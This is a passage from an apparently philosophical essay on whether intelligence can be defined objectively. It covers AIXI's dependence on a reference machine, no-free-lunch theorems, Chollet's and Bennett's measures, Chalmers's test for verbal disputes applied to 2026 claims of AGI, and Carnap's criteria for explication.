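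Leike and Hutter show that AIXI can score almost 0 while other agents score almost 1. They discount later rewards and scale the total to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that, in one environment, the first action chosen by AIXI as built on one machine leads to a reward of 0 forever, and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. If this environment has 99 per cent of the weight, that version of AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. The same argument works for any positive number in place of 0.01, however small.

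In that case AIXI uses one machine and the examiner uses another. If both use the same machine, AIXI has the top score by definition, but it may still behave very badly. For any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, such as "always do nothing", an environment could behave normally while the agent follows the rule but never reward the agent again once it breaks the rule. Leike and Hutter call a weighting that strongly favours this environment a *dogmatic prior*.

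Suppose the punishing environment has a hundred times the weight of the ordinary mixture of environments. While AIXI follows the rule, the two predict the same observations and rewards, so nothing it observes can change the ratio of 100 to 1. If it breaks the rule, it can expect a reward of at most 1/101, or about 0.0099. So AIXI will follow the rule as long as it can expect more than 0.01 from doing so.

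Even if the rule is a poor one that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will follow it and do worse than someone tossing a coin. Leike and Hutter also prove that computable rules can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score on the original machine. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior will therefore score close to the minimum there too.

A poor rule can also score near the top. For any computable rule, including doing nothing, there is a dogmatic prior that makes AIXI follow the rule for as long as the remaining rewards make an appreciable difference. AIXI has the highest score under its own prior, so the rule must score almost as high.

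For agents with a limited lifetime, there is a machine on which all agents score the same. Suppose an agent has two possible actions. Each program on this machine starts with one bit for every step of the agent's life, and when a step's bit is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one. All combinations of these bits have equal weight, so the agent's choices make no difference to its average score.

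If one agent did at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, it would rank higher whichever machine we used to weight the environments. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates another in this way when we include all computable environments. If two agents ever act differently after the same history, there is an environment that leads both to that point and then rewards only the first agent's choice, and another that rewards only the second's. So if they differ while rewards still count, we can put either agent ahead by giving the right environment enough weight.

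These results show what is possible, and many of the machines are contrived. AIXI also still learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes but, according to Leike and Hutter, it explores too little to correct its initial bias. Tor Lattimore devised an agent that explores more and whose performance, averaged over time, approaches the best available to it whatever the reference machine. But it has to try actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard by falling into a trap, where even the best available performance may be poor.

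*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) accepts that a bad weighting can stop AIXI from ever acting optimally. *From AGI to ASI* says the main difficulty is that nobody can compute AIXI or the intelligence score. But even a computable version would need a reference machine.

### The search for a natural machine

Müller's second computer looks rigged, so we might want to exclude machines like it and keep the natural ones. He tried to do this by comparing how easily machines imitate one another. His rigged computer needs one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary one needs about a million bits to imitate the rigged one. Suppose we start with any universal machine, feed it random bits, switch to whichever universal machine it then imitates, and repeat. We might expect to spend most of our time at natural machines, and the share of time at each would measure how natural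 it is.

Müller proved that no such long-run shares exist for the set of all universal machines. There is an endless series of machines in which each leads to the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1, so we may keep moving along it and never return. The shares exist for some smaller sets of machines, but someone has to choose which set to use.

Müller also gives a more general reason for pessimism. To describe a box of gas as a string of bits, we could list the particles' positions first or their velocities first, and a program can convert either code into the other. If one set of machines seems natural, we have equally good reason to call another set natural if it differs only by such a conversion. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on machines must fail. This goes beyond what he proved, since someone might find a reason to prefer one code, but the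 reason couldn't just be that the code can describe everything, because all the codes can.

Another proposal is to accept only machines that can exchange programs with some standard machine using short translators. This excludes Müller's rigged computer, but it doesn't obviously exclude the dogmatic ones. With a threshold of 0.01, a dogmatic machine can imitate the standard one using a 7-bit translator. The translator in the other direction can be fairly short if the rule is simple, as "do nothing" is. Leike and Hutter add that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone must choose the standard machine.

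*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers only a partial answer. If a class of machines has desirable properties for prediction, it can't allow arbitrary weights. This helps guide the search for a natural machine but doesn't identify one.

### Giving every problem equal weight

With a finite number of problems, we could try to be neutral by weighting them all equally. *No-free-lunch theorems* show that every method then does equally well on average. Lattimore and Hutter prove a simple version in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011). Suppose a program has seen some cards, each red or black, and must guess the colours of the rest. If every arrangement of colours counts equally, the next card is red in half of the arrangements that fit the cards already seen, and black in the other half. Every method therefore gets half of the unseen cards wrong on average,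 including always guessing red.

Some critics think these theorems make universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter correctly reply that their measure doesn't weight all problems equally. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) adds that equal weighting is a very strong assumption, because it implies that we can learn nothing about the other cards from the ones we have seen. If the problems we meet are in fact simple, a preference for simplicity is enough to learn them, which is a good reason to use Occam's razor in practice. But the theorems also show that one learner can rank above another only if some problems count for more than others, and we still have to choose which ones.

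### Choosing the tasks openly

The AI researcher François Chollet doesn't try to avoid this choice. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a chosen scope of tasks. Roughly, each task contributes

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of a good solution is missing from what the system started with and the simplest solution that worked in training.

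Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.6, and both start with 0.1 of prior knowledge. If one needs 0.2 of experience and the other 0.5, dividing difficulty by the sum of prior knowledge and experience gives 0.6/0.3 = 2 and 0.6/0.6 = 1, so the first system learned twice as efficiently. A program that contained all the answers from the start would score close to zero, however well it performed, because it would need almost no generalisation to do the task.

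Chollet thinks human intelligence is specialised. People are good at finding the shortest route through a few points, but they do worse than a very simple program at finding the longest. He calls the value of one scope over another "entirely subjective" and recommends using tasks that matter to humans. Someone also has to decide how much each task is worth and how much skill counts as solving it. He measures knowledge and difficulty by program length, so he needs a fixed reference machine as well. He offers his definition as a useful guide for research, not as the one true definition, so none of this refutes it.

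### Letting the environments vote

In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Alexander (2019) avoids program lengths by letting each environment "vote" for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it. Arrow's theorem rules out good voting rules for a finite number of voters, but here there are infinitely many. Alexander uses an *ultrafilter*, which specifies which groups of environments are big enough to win, meaning that they decide the result. When the environments are split in two, exactly one group wins. The overlap of two winning groups also wins, and so does any group that contains a winning one. These rules prevent cycles, because if A beats B throughout one winning group and B beats C throughout another, then A beats C throughout their overlap, which also wins, so A beats C overall.

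Someone still has to choose the environments and the ultrafilter. Suppose A does better in all the even-numbered environments and B in all the odd-numbered ones. Under some ultrafilters A counts as more intelligent, under others B does, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either kind. Mathematicians can prove that there are ultrafilters that don't make every comparison depend on a single environment, but nobody can write one down.

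Under this method, a third agent can also do better than A in every odd-numbered environment and still rank level with A. Suppose this agent can tell from its first observation whether its environment is even- or odd-numbered, and then acts like A in the even ones and like B in the odd ones. If the even group wins, the two agents rank equally. Alexander calls the ultrafilter a "catch-all parameter" that may stand in for several hidden choices, such as how much risk an agent should take.

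### Including the body and the world

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2024) argues that it is a mistake to assess software on its own, because what a program does depends on the hardware that runs it, and whether it succeeds depends on its environment. Bennett calls this mistake "computational dualism", after Descartes's division of mind from body, and instead describes software, hardware and environment as one system.

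He recommends choosing the *weakest* rule that fits the examples, meaning the one that leaves the most possibilities open, rather than the shortest. He argues that if all tasks are equally likely, the weakest correct rule has the best chance of working on new ones. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) reports that choosing weak rules rather than simple ones improved the rate of generalisation by 110 to 500 per cent in experiments with binary arithmetic.

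Counting possibilities avoids program lengths, but the count depends on the *vocabulary*, the set of basic statements we can use to describe the system. Suppose one rule is compatible with three descriptions and another with two, so the first is weaker. Now suppose we add to the vocabulary a statement that is compatible with both of the second rule's descriptions but with none of the first's. Each of the second rule's descriptions can now include the new statement or leave it out, which makes four. The first rule still has three, so the second is now weaker, although the world hasn't changed.

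Bennett could reply that we should use every possible statement, which is where he places the upper limit of intelligence. But he acknowledges that real systems have finite vocabularies, and someone would still have to say what the basic states of the world are. He also leaves open which outputs count as correct. He treats all tasks as equally likely because anything else would imply that the environment favours some goals. This assumption isn't neutral either, since a different vocabulary produces a different list of tasks.

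His later paper has a simpler comparison, in which A is more adaptable than B if A completes every task that B completes and others too. This needs no weights, but it is again a dominance comparison, so it doesn't rank two systems when each completes a task that the other can't.

### Do reasonable choices agree?

A defender of universal intelligence can admit that someone must still choose a reference machine, but argue that reasonable choices give the same result in most comparisons that matter. Legg and Hutter say that natural changes of reference machine had little effect on how their simple example agents ranked, and they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines too.

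The theorem about constants gives this reply little support. It guarantees the order of two agents only if one scores more than 2²ᶜ times as much as the other, which is about a million times if the translators are just 10 bits long. Gaps can't be that large if a random agent scores reasonably well. Legg and Joel Veness, for example, chose weights that give a random agent a score of ½. No agent can score more than twice that, so the theorem wouldn't guarantee that any agent is more intelligent than a random one.

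A better argument for the reply is that some comparisons are very one-sided. Suppose one agent succeeds in nine environments out of ten and another succeeds only in the tenth. The first agent scores higher unless the tenth environment has more weight than the other nine combined. So a program that can learn many things will probably rank above Deep Blue on any machine that nobody has designed to favour Deep Blue.

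Testers can also choose questions whose answers don't depend much on the machine. Legg and Hutter describe the C-Test, which José Hernández-Orallo developed from similar mathematics. It asks people to continue sequences such as a, d, g, j, where one pattern is so much simpler than any alternative that m remains the right answer even if program lengths change moderately. Some conclusions, such as Choi's about whether a system's density rises without limit, don't depend on the machine at all, because a constant makes no difference in the long run.

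Closer comparisons don't have this protection. Three bits were enough to reverse the order of A and B, which succeed in different environments. The leading AI models are often more like A and B than like a broad learner and Deep Blue, because each is ahead on some tests and behind on others.

It is also hard to say what makes a machine a reasonable choice without referring to human interests. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* suggests that natural programming languages might give similar program lengths. But people designed the languages we use, and gave them short commands for things people often want to do. If measures based on those languages all ranked a person above an octopus, this might be partly because the languages describe human tasks briefly. A language designed for controlling eight flexible arms would have short commands for movements that might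 take pages of code in ours.

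## Is a dispute over whether something is intelligent about facts or about words?

Suppose one person measures intelligence with a programming language designed for eight flexible arms and ranks an octopus above a human. Another uses an ordinary one and ranks the human first. They may still agree about everything the octopus and the human can do. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises only because people disagree about what a word means.

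One of his examples comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping it between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. If it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, he does. If it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, behind it and on its other side, he doesn't, because the squirrel always faces him. Once people distinguish these two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

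Most words are harder to define than "going round", so Chalmers offers a test that doesn't need definitions. We ban the disputed word and its synonyms, then look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the two sides still disagree about. That disagreement has to be part of the original dispute, which roughly means that settling it either way would settle the original too. If we find such a sentence, the dispute wasn't wholly verbal, and the two sides can argue about that sentence instead. If the sentence contains another suspicious word, we ban that too. If we find no such sentence, the dispute was about words. Chalmers makes an exception for words so basic that no others can replace them, as may be true of "good".

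Whether a dispute is about words depends on who is having it, and many disputes are only partly verbal. One way to tell is to ban the disputed word and see whether any disagreement remains. People arguing over whether a man is a murderer can still disagree about whether he stabbed anyone. If they are arguing over whether Pluto is a planet, there may be nothing left to dispute, since they agree about its size and orbit. The two biologists who watched the same octopus may also disagree only about a word, since both accept that it solves new problems and that neither of them has seen it reason about abstract relations. But if one of them expects it to pass a test of abstract reasoning next month and the other doesn't, they also disagree about a fact.

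Chalmers suggests handling questions like "What is intelligence?" by replacing the word "intelligence" with numbered terms. For example, intelligence₁ could be the capacity to acquire new abilities, and intelligence₂ the ability to deal with problems now. People who disagreed about whether a young child is more intelligent than an adult may then agree that the child has more intelligence₁ and the adult more intelligence₂.

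A verbal dispute can still matter. If a contract promises a company a bonus when its machine becomes "as intelligent as a person", a court has to decide what those words mean, even if everyone agrees about what the machine can do. Vermeulen (2018), in *Verbal Disputes and the Varieties of Verbalness*, objects that accounts like Chalmers's miss some merely verbal disputes and rely on too much theory. Chalmers offers the test only as a rule of thumb, though, and its main use here is to find factual disagreements, which doesn't require a perfect definition of "verbal".

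### Has general intelligence already arrived?

The comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, provoked this kind of dispute. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes, using a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They thought any exact threshold would be arbitrary, so they relied on clear cases. People have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator doesn't, however good it is at sums. They judged general intelligence by breadth, meaning ability in many fields, and depth, meaning strong performance in each.

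Chen and colleagues' argument, as Johnson described it for their university, has three tiers of evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, at the level of the Turing test. The second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals, PhD-level work in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues held that the leading models had already reached the first two, and that we don't demand the third of people.

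They also argued that we should judge machines as we judge one another, by inferring intelligence from behaviour without looking inside anyone's head. Philosophers call this an inference to the best explanation, and James Moor made a similar argument about the Turing test.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus disagree with Chen and colleagues about what the models can do. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that companies train models on material like the tests, so high scores are weak evidence of how models will cope when conditions change. They cite a comparison in which models and people judged the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as the people, but they stayed confident where there was little evidence and the people held back. Even if we banned the term "general intelligence", the two groups would still disagree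 about how well models handle unfamiliar problems, and experimenters can investigate that.

The evidence has changed since then. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard set-up, and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. In this test, a system has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions, so the results are hard to reconcile with the view that models succeed only at what they have practised. But the gap between the scores shows how much a result can depend on what we count as part of the system.

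Quattrociocchi and colleagues also complain that Chen and colleagues have weakened the meaning of "artificial general intelligence", which used to require robust, flexible competence in new situations. That is a claim about how the term has been used, which a historian could check without learning what a model can do.

Other disagreements are more clearly about words. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had been achieved. He meant that an AI agent could create an app that was briefly worth a billion dollars. He also said that 100,000 such agents had no chance of building Nvidia. Someone could agree with him about what agents can and can't do and still deny that AGI had been achieved. In September 2026, Huang again said that it had, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society points out that neither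 gave a definition or a test, so it is hard to know what someone who disagreed would be denying.

The dispute over whether general intelligence requires a body is partly about words and partly about facts. Chen and colleagues argue that it doesn't, since Stephen Hawking's physical limitations took nothing away from his intelligence. The philosopher Daniel Story, responding in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, found this inconsistent. If general intelligence means doing almost all the cognitive tasks that people do, and controlling one's movements is one of them, a system that can't move falls short by Chen and colleagues' own definition. They all agree about what the models can move, so this is a question about the word "cognitive". Will Conner argued that a body may matter because it lets a system adapt to feedback from its surroundings. Whether systems learn less well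 without one is a factual question.

### Only one black box?

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also writing at Daily Nous, accepts that we infer intelligence from behaviour but says we should use everything else we know too. We can usually tell at a glance that the fruit in a shop grew on a plant. If we learned that factories were making convincing imitations, a glance would no longer be enough. Likewise, the fact that a speaker is human is evidence about how she produces her answers, and we lack that evidence for a machine.

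This is a good reason to test machines more widely than people. A law student who passes an exam can probably also explain the case to a client, but a model with the same mark may not be able to. Maudlin goes further and says that no amount of good output would be enough to show intelligence, because a lookup table could produce it. He thinks language models have shown that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being bigger than the universe. But that assumes the models are unintelligent, which is what he needs to show. Block's table stores every reply separately, while a language model uses the same parts to produce countless replies, so the case against the table doesn't automatically apply to the model. If Maudlin accepted everything Chen and colleagues believe about what a model does and how, and refused to call it intelligent only because the process is too unlike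 ours, the rest of their dispute would be about words.

In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues against treating people and language models alike as black boxes that we can judge only by their outputs. We don't fully know how human minds work, and we formed the concept of intelligence from them. But engineers built language models and know that they work by statistically optimising the prediction of text. Vannacci thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, without appealing to intelligence. To establish AGI, he says, someone would have to find behaviour that the mechanism can't fully explain.

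That condition is too strong. A full account of a model's mechanism needn't rule out intelligence, any more than a full explanation of a mathematician's brain would show that she hadn't been thinking. Vannacci could answer that people count as intelligent whatever we discover, because the concept comes from them. But then he would be excluding the models because of how he uses the word, not because their mechanism is known.

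Engineers also know less than he suggests. They know that they trained a model to predict text, much as biologists know that natural selection favoured ancestors who left more offspring. Neither fact explains how a particular model or person solves an equation. Leon Bergen, a colleague of Chen's (not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests), told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". The two sides therefore disagree about a factual question, how models produce their answers, and researchers can make progress on it without using the word "intelligent".

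*Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail* quotes Edward Feser's reply to Chen and colleagues. He accuses them of asking what would lead us to judge a machine intelligent, when they should ask what would make it intelligent. They do answer the second question, by saying that broad and deep cognitive abilities make a machine intelligent. Feser wants something more, which would separate genuine intelligence from a clever simulation. If he means an inner process, he can describe it without the word "intelligent". If he means conscious understanding, there may be no simpler words for it, and the dispute could be about facts even though neither side can state it without "intelligent" or "understanding".

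Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, sees "AGI" as a choice of category. He is less concerned with whether the label is true than with its effect on people who hear it, and worries that it encourages them to trust a machine's judgement where they shouldn't. That is a reason to use the word carefully, but it isn't evidence about the models' abilities. Someone who shared his worry could still agree with Chen and colleagues about every test result. The philosophy blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) concludes that human-level intelligence is a tangle of abilities, so the answer to the question in *Nature* may be yes in one sense and no in another.

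### Is anything generally intelligent?

Chen and colleagues assume that people have general intelligence, and set aside the view that nobody does because they think it is too remote from most discussion of AI. Yet Yann LeCun, one of the field's best-known researchers, holds that view. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said on a podcast that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised. He gave the example of chess, which we play badly because we can't remember enough of the possible continuations.

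Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but said the brain's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

Numbering the senses of "general" helps here too. Let general₁ mean able to learn any computable task with unlimited time, memory and data, and general₂ mean able to do well at nearly all possible tasks with the resources available.

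Nobody is general₂. Suppose a task gives someone 60 yes-or-no facts and requires a yes-or-no answer. There are 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, combinations of facts. Each could call for either answer, so there are about 2 to the power of 10¹⁸ such tasks. A brain that stored 10¹⁵ bits would have at most 2 to the power of 10¹⁵ states, so it could represent only a tiny share of them. The same is true of any machine anyone could build. Hassabis has no reason to deny this, since he accepts that finite systems specialise.

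Whether people are general₁ is less clear. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) call it "far from an obvious fact" but say that it wouldn't matter. They have a point, because although a person with unlimited paper and time could carry out any program, so could a cheap laptop with unlimited memory. Hassabis was talking about learning, which is more demanding than following instructions, but a laptop can run learning programs too.

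Nothing is general₂, and almost any computer may be general₁, so it is more useful to ask how many kinds of task something can learn with the resources it has, and how quickly. On that question LeCun and Hassabis disagree less than they seem to, since Goldfeder and colleagues say that people can do or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things".

Goldfeder and colleagues also claim that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, isn't "objectively good at chess", only good by human standards. Chalmers mentions a similar disagreement over whether the basketball player Michael Jordan is tall, in which one speaker means tall for an academic and the other tall for a basketball player. It is an objective fact that Carlsen beats nearly everyone and loses to the best programs. Calling him bad at chess is still a comparison, but with computers instead of people.

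### A replacement for "general"

Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to aim for *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* instead of AGI. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and also adapt to useful tasks humans can't do. They propose measuring it by how fast a system learns new skills.

Goldfeder and colleagues say a definition must be feasible, consistent and assessable, and argue that rival definitions fail. Universal intelligence isn't feasible, because no finite system can do well in every computable environment. Hendrycks and his colleagues' definition of AGI isn't consistent, because it calls a system general when the system only matches the range of an educated adult. OpenAI's definition, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, isn't assessable, because testers would have to check an ever-growing list of tasks. Goldfeder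 and colleagues answer the objection that this is a quarrel about the word "general" by saying that words matter when they define a whole field's goal, since researchers who think humans are general may settle for imitating them.

That is a fair reply, but their own definition has trouble with the same criteria. Taken literally, it isn't feasible, because people can already play noughts and crosses perfectly and no machine can do better. They could fix this by writing "match or exceed". More seriously, they don't say what makes a task useful, and they consider that question largely separate from their argument. But suppose one system learns to fold laundry in 2 days and to predict how proteins fold in 20, while another takes 20 days for laundry and 2 for proteins. Nobody can say which adapts faster overall without deciding how much each task matters.

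Goldfeder and colleagues' slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the one that folds our laundry. This is partly a testable prediction that specialists will outperform systems that do both. But they allow that one large model might do both well by sending each task to a specialised part of itself. Whether to call that model a generalist or a team of specialists looks like another question about words.

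The two disputes divide roughly as follows:

| | Has AI reached human-level intelligence? | Does general intelligence exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | How well models handle unfamiliar problems, and how they produce their answers | What people and machines can learn and how fast, and whether specialists do better |
| Usage | Whether "general intelligence" requires a body, conscious understanding or a human-like process | Whether "general" means a wide range of tasks or every possible task |
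| Values | How far to trust the models, and which abilities matter most | What AI researchers should aim for, and which tasks are useful |

### How one definition can be better than another

If usage disputes have no true answer, we might seem free to define intelligence however we like. Rudolf Carnap thought otherwise. He called replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one *explication*. He held that an explication can't strictly be right or wrong, but that one can be more satisfactory than another. Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, applies Carnap's four criteria:

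- *Similarity.* We can use the new concept in most cases where we used the old one, although the two may differ considerably.
- *Exactness.* Precise rules govern the new concept and connect it with other scientific concepts.
- *Fruitfulness.* The new concept helps us state many general laws.
- *Simplicity.* The new concept is as simple as the other criteria allow.

If we defined intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres, the definition would be exact and simple, but it would be too different from what people ordinarily mean by the word.

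Carnap's example was "fish". People once used the word for almost anything that lived in the sea, including whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes them, which Carnap called *Piscis*. The new concept matched the old one less closely, but zoologists could state many more generalisations about the animals that remained.

Chalmers quotes a passage from *Moby-Dick* in which the narrator, Ishmael, knows that whales have lungs and warm blood but still insists that they are fish. He and the naturalist Linnaeus, who separated whales from fish, needn't disagree about any other fact about whales. But Linnaeus's concept of fish was better for zoology because of what the animals are like, not because of his taste. Ishmael's concept may suit a sailor. Biologists who want to group animals by ancestry need a third concept, because Linnaeus's puts lungfish with salmon,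 and a lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a salmon.

Carnap also noticed that people who argued over definitions of "probability" were often trying to define different things. Some meant how strongly the evidence supports a claim, and others meant how often something happens in the long run. Suppose a coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, but you know only that it is biased, not which way. Your evidence supports heads to degree 0.5, while the long-run frequency is 0.8. Both numbers are correct, and no single definition of probability could give both. People who argue over definitions of "intelligence" may also be trying to define different things, as the case of the child and the adult suggests.

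Joseph Chen nevertheless looks for a single definition that works for comparing people with machines. He considers six candidates: scores on IQ tests, solving complex problems, maximising reward, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently, and predicting. A candidate can meet some criteria for a good definition and fail others. An IQ score, for example, is fairly exact and has been fruitful in research on people, but it ranks a person within a human group, so it is a poor way to compare a person with a machine.

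Chen thinks prediction does best but doesn't explain how predictions lead to useful behaviour. His own proposal, the *Extended Predictive Hypothesis*, is that intelligence combines the ability to predict the future accurately with the ability to benefit from those predictions. A program that forecast the weather perfectly and did nothing with its forecasts would have only the first ability.

The proposal has mixed results by Carnap's criteria. It is similar enough to the everyday concept to cover a crow that hides food for later or an investor who sees a crash coming. It fits a mathematician less well, because when she proves a theorem about prime numbers, she isn't obviously predicting the future, and the theorem may never benefit her. If predicting which steps will work counts, it is hard to think of any reasoning that wouldn't.

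Exactness is a bigger problem. Chen warns against words that mean different things for people and machines, such as "memory", since we can add memory to a computer but not to a person. "Benefit" seems worse by that standard, because it is unclear whether anything benefits a language model. Even for people, benefit depends on more than intelligence. If two investors foresee that a share will double, one with £100 to invest gains £100 and one with £10,000 gains £10,000. Comparing percentages would make them equal, but no similar correction works for a prisoner who foresees everything and can do nothing about it.

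Chen says that only the future can show how fruitful a definition is. Prediction looks promising, since engineers train language models to predict text and some neuroscientists describe the brain as a predictor. His proposal is more complicated than prediction alone because it adds benefit and divides predictions into spontaneous and reactive ones. It could be useful for studying agents that act on forecasts, but the case for using it universally is weak. Carnap's criteria also have no fixed weights, so when one definition is more exact and another more fruitful, ranking them raises the same problem as ranking systems with different strengths.

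### Could scientists discover what intelligence is?

Some concepts are fruitful because they match a division that already exists in nature, which philosophers call a *natural kind*. Gold is one, because all gold has the same atomic structure, which explains its colour, density and resistance to rust. Richard Boyd argued that a kind can also be a cluster of properties that usually occur together because of common causes, even if no single property is essential. For example, crows share their beaks, calls and habits because they inherit them and breed with one another, but a crow born without a voice is still a crow.

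If intelligence is a cluster like this, defining it is partly a matter of discovery. Someone who defined it by vocabulary alone would pick out one symptom and miss what holds the cluster together. They could also make worse predictions, for example about a clever child who had just moved to a new country.

Human abilities form a cluster, since scores on different mental tests are correlated. Boyd's account doesn't require such a cluster to have a single common cause. So if abilities help one another grow, as mutualists think, human intelligence could be a natural kind even if *g* is only a summary of those correlations.

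A single kind is much less likely to include people, octopuses and language models, because the same causes would have to make abilities cluster in all three. A language model's scores may rise together because its makers aimed at many tests at once, which isn't how a child's abilities develop. The clusters also look different, as GPT-5's uneven profile showed. Researchers may find a deeper similarity, perhaps in how brains and models represent what they learn, but correlations between test scores can't show it.

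Even discovering a natural kind wouldn't settle every question about how to use a word. Biologists discovered that whales have more in common with cows than with cod, but they still had to decide to stop calling whales "fish". If psychologists found one process behind all human reasoning, and octopuses lacked it, we could reserve "intelligent" for creatures with that process or keep using the word more broadly. The discovery would give us a good reason to mark the difference, but we could do that with a new word.

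### Do values get in the way?

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that people disagree about definitions of intelligence because they have different values. They call intelligence a *thick concept*, meaning that, like health, it both describes something and evaluates it. Following the philosopher Stephen Cave and others, they argue that anyone who defines or measures such a concept builds ethical values into it. For instance, OpenAI's definition of AGI counts only economically valuable work and so treats other work as less important. Some researchers leave out physical tasks, while the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a machine has to go into an average American home and make coffee.

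People with other values could propose other tests. City News Service's *Who Defines Reality* describes one from the philosopher Bai Tongdong, who draws on the Confucian thinker Mencius. Bai would ask whether a machine can recognise suffering and respond with compassion, though he doubts that even a perfect response would distinguish moral intelligence from a convincing simulation.

Values don't explain all the disagreement. LeCun and Hassabis might want machines to do the same things and still use "general" differently. Quattrociocchi and colleagues disagree with Chen and colleagues about what models can do. Calling someone intelligent also doesn't always express approval of what they do. A detective can call a fraudster highly intelligent and wish he were less intelligent. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues have a stronger case that values affect the choice of tasks, because nobody can test everything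 and somebody has to decide which tasks are worth including.

That choice doesn't prevent objective findings. Wozniak's test may reflect his interest in household tasks, but a robot that enters a kitchen and doesn't make coffee fails it, whatever anyone values. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves accept that people can compare systems consistently by a shared standard without believing it is the only objective one. Similarly, we care about blood pressure because we want to avoid strokes, but a nurse can still misread the gauge.

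Value judgements can still affect the result after someone has chosen the standard. A judge has to decide how bad the coffee can be before the robot fails, and a company might choose the tasks only after seeing which ones its model does well on. Testers can reduce both problems by publishing the tasks and the pass marks in advance.

Some standards also depend on what society values at the time. Suppose an economy pays £60 billion a year for bookkeeping and £40 billion for nursing, and a system outperforms people at bookkeeping but can't nurse. Measured by pay, it outperforms them at 60 per cent of the work, so it passes OpenAI's test. If nurses' pay then doubles, the total rises to £140 billion and the system's share falls to 43 per cent, so it fails. Both results are objective, but they differ only because nurses' wages rose.
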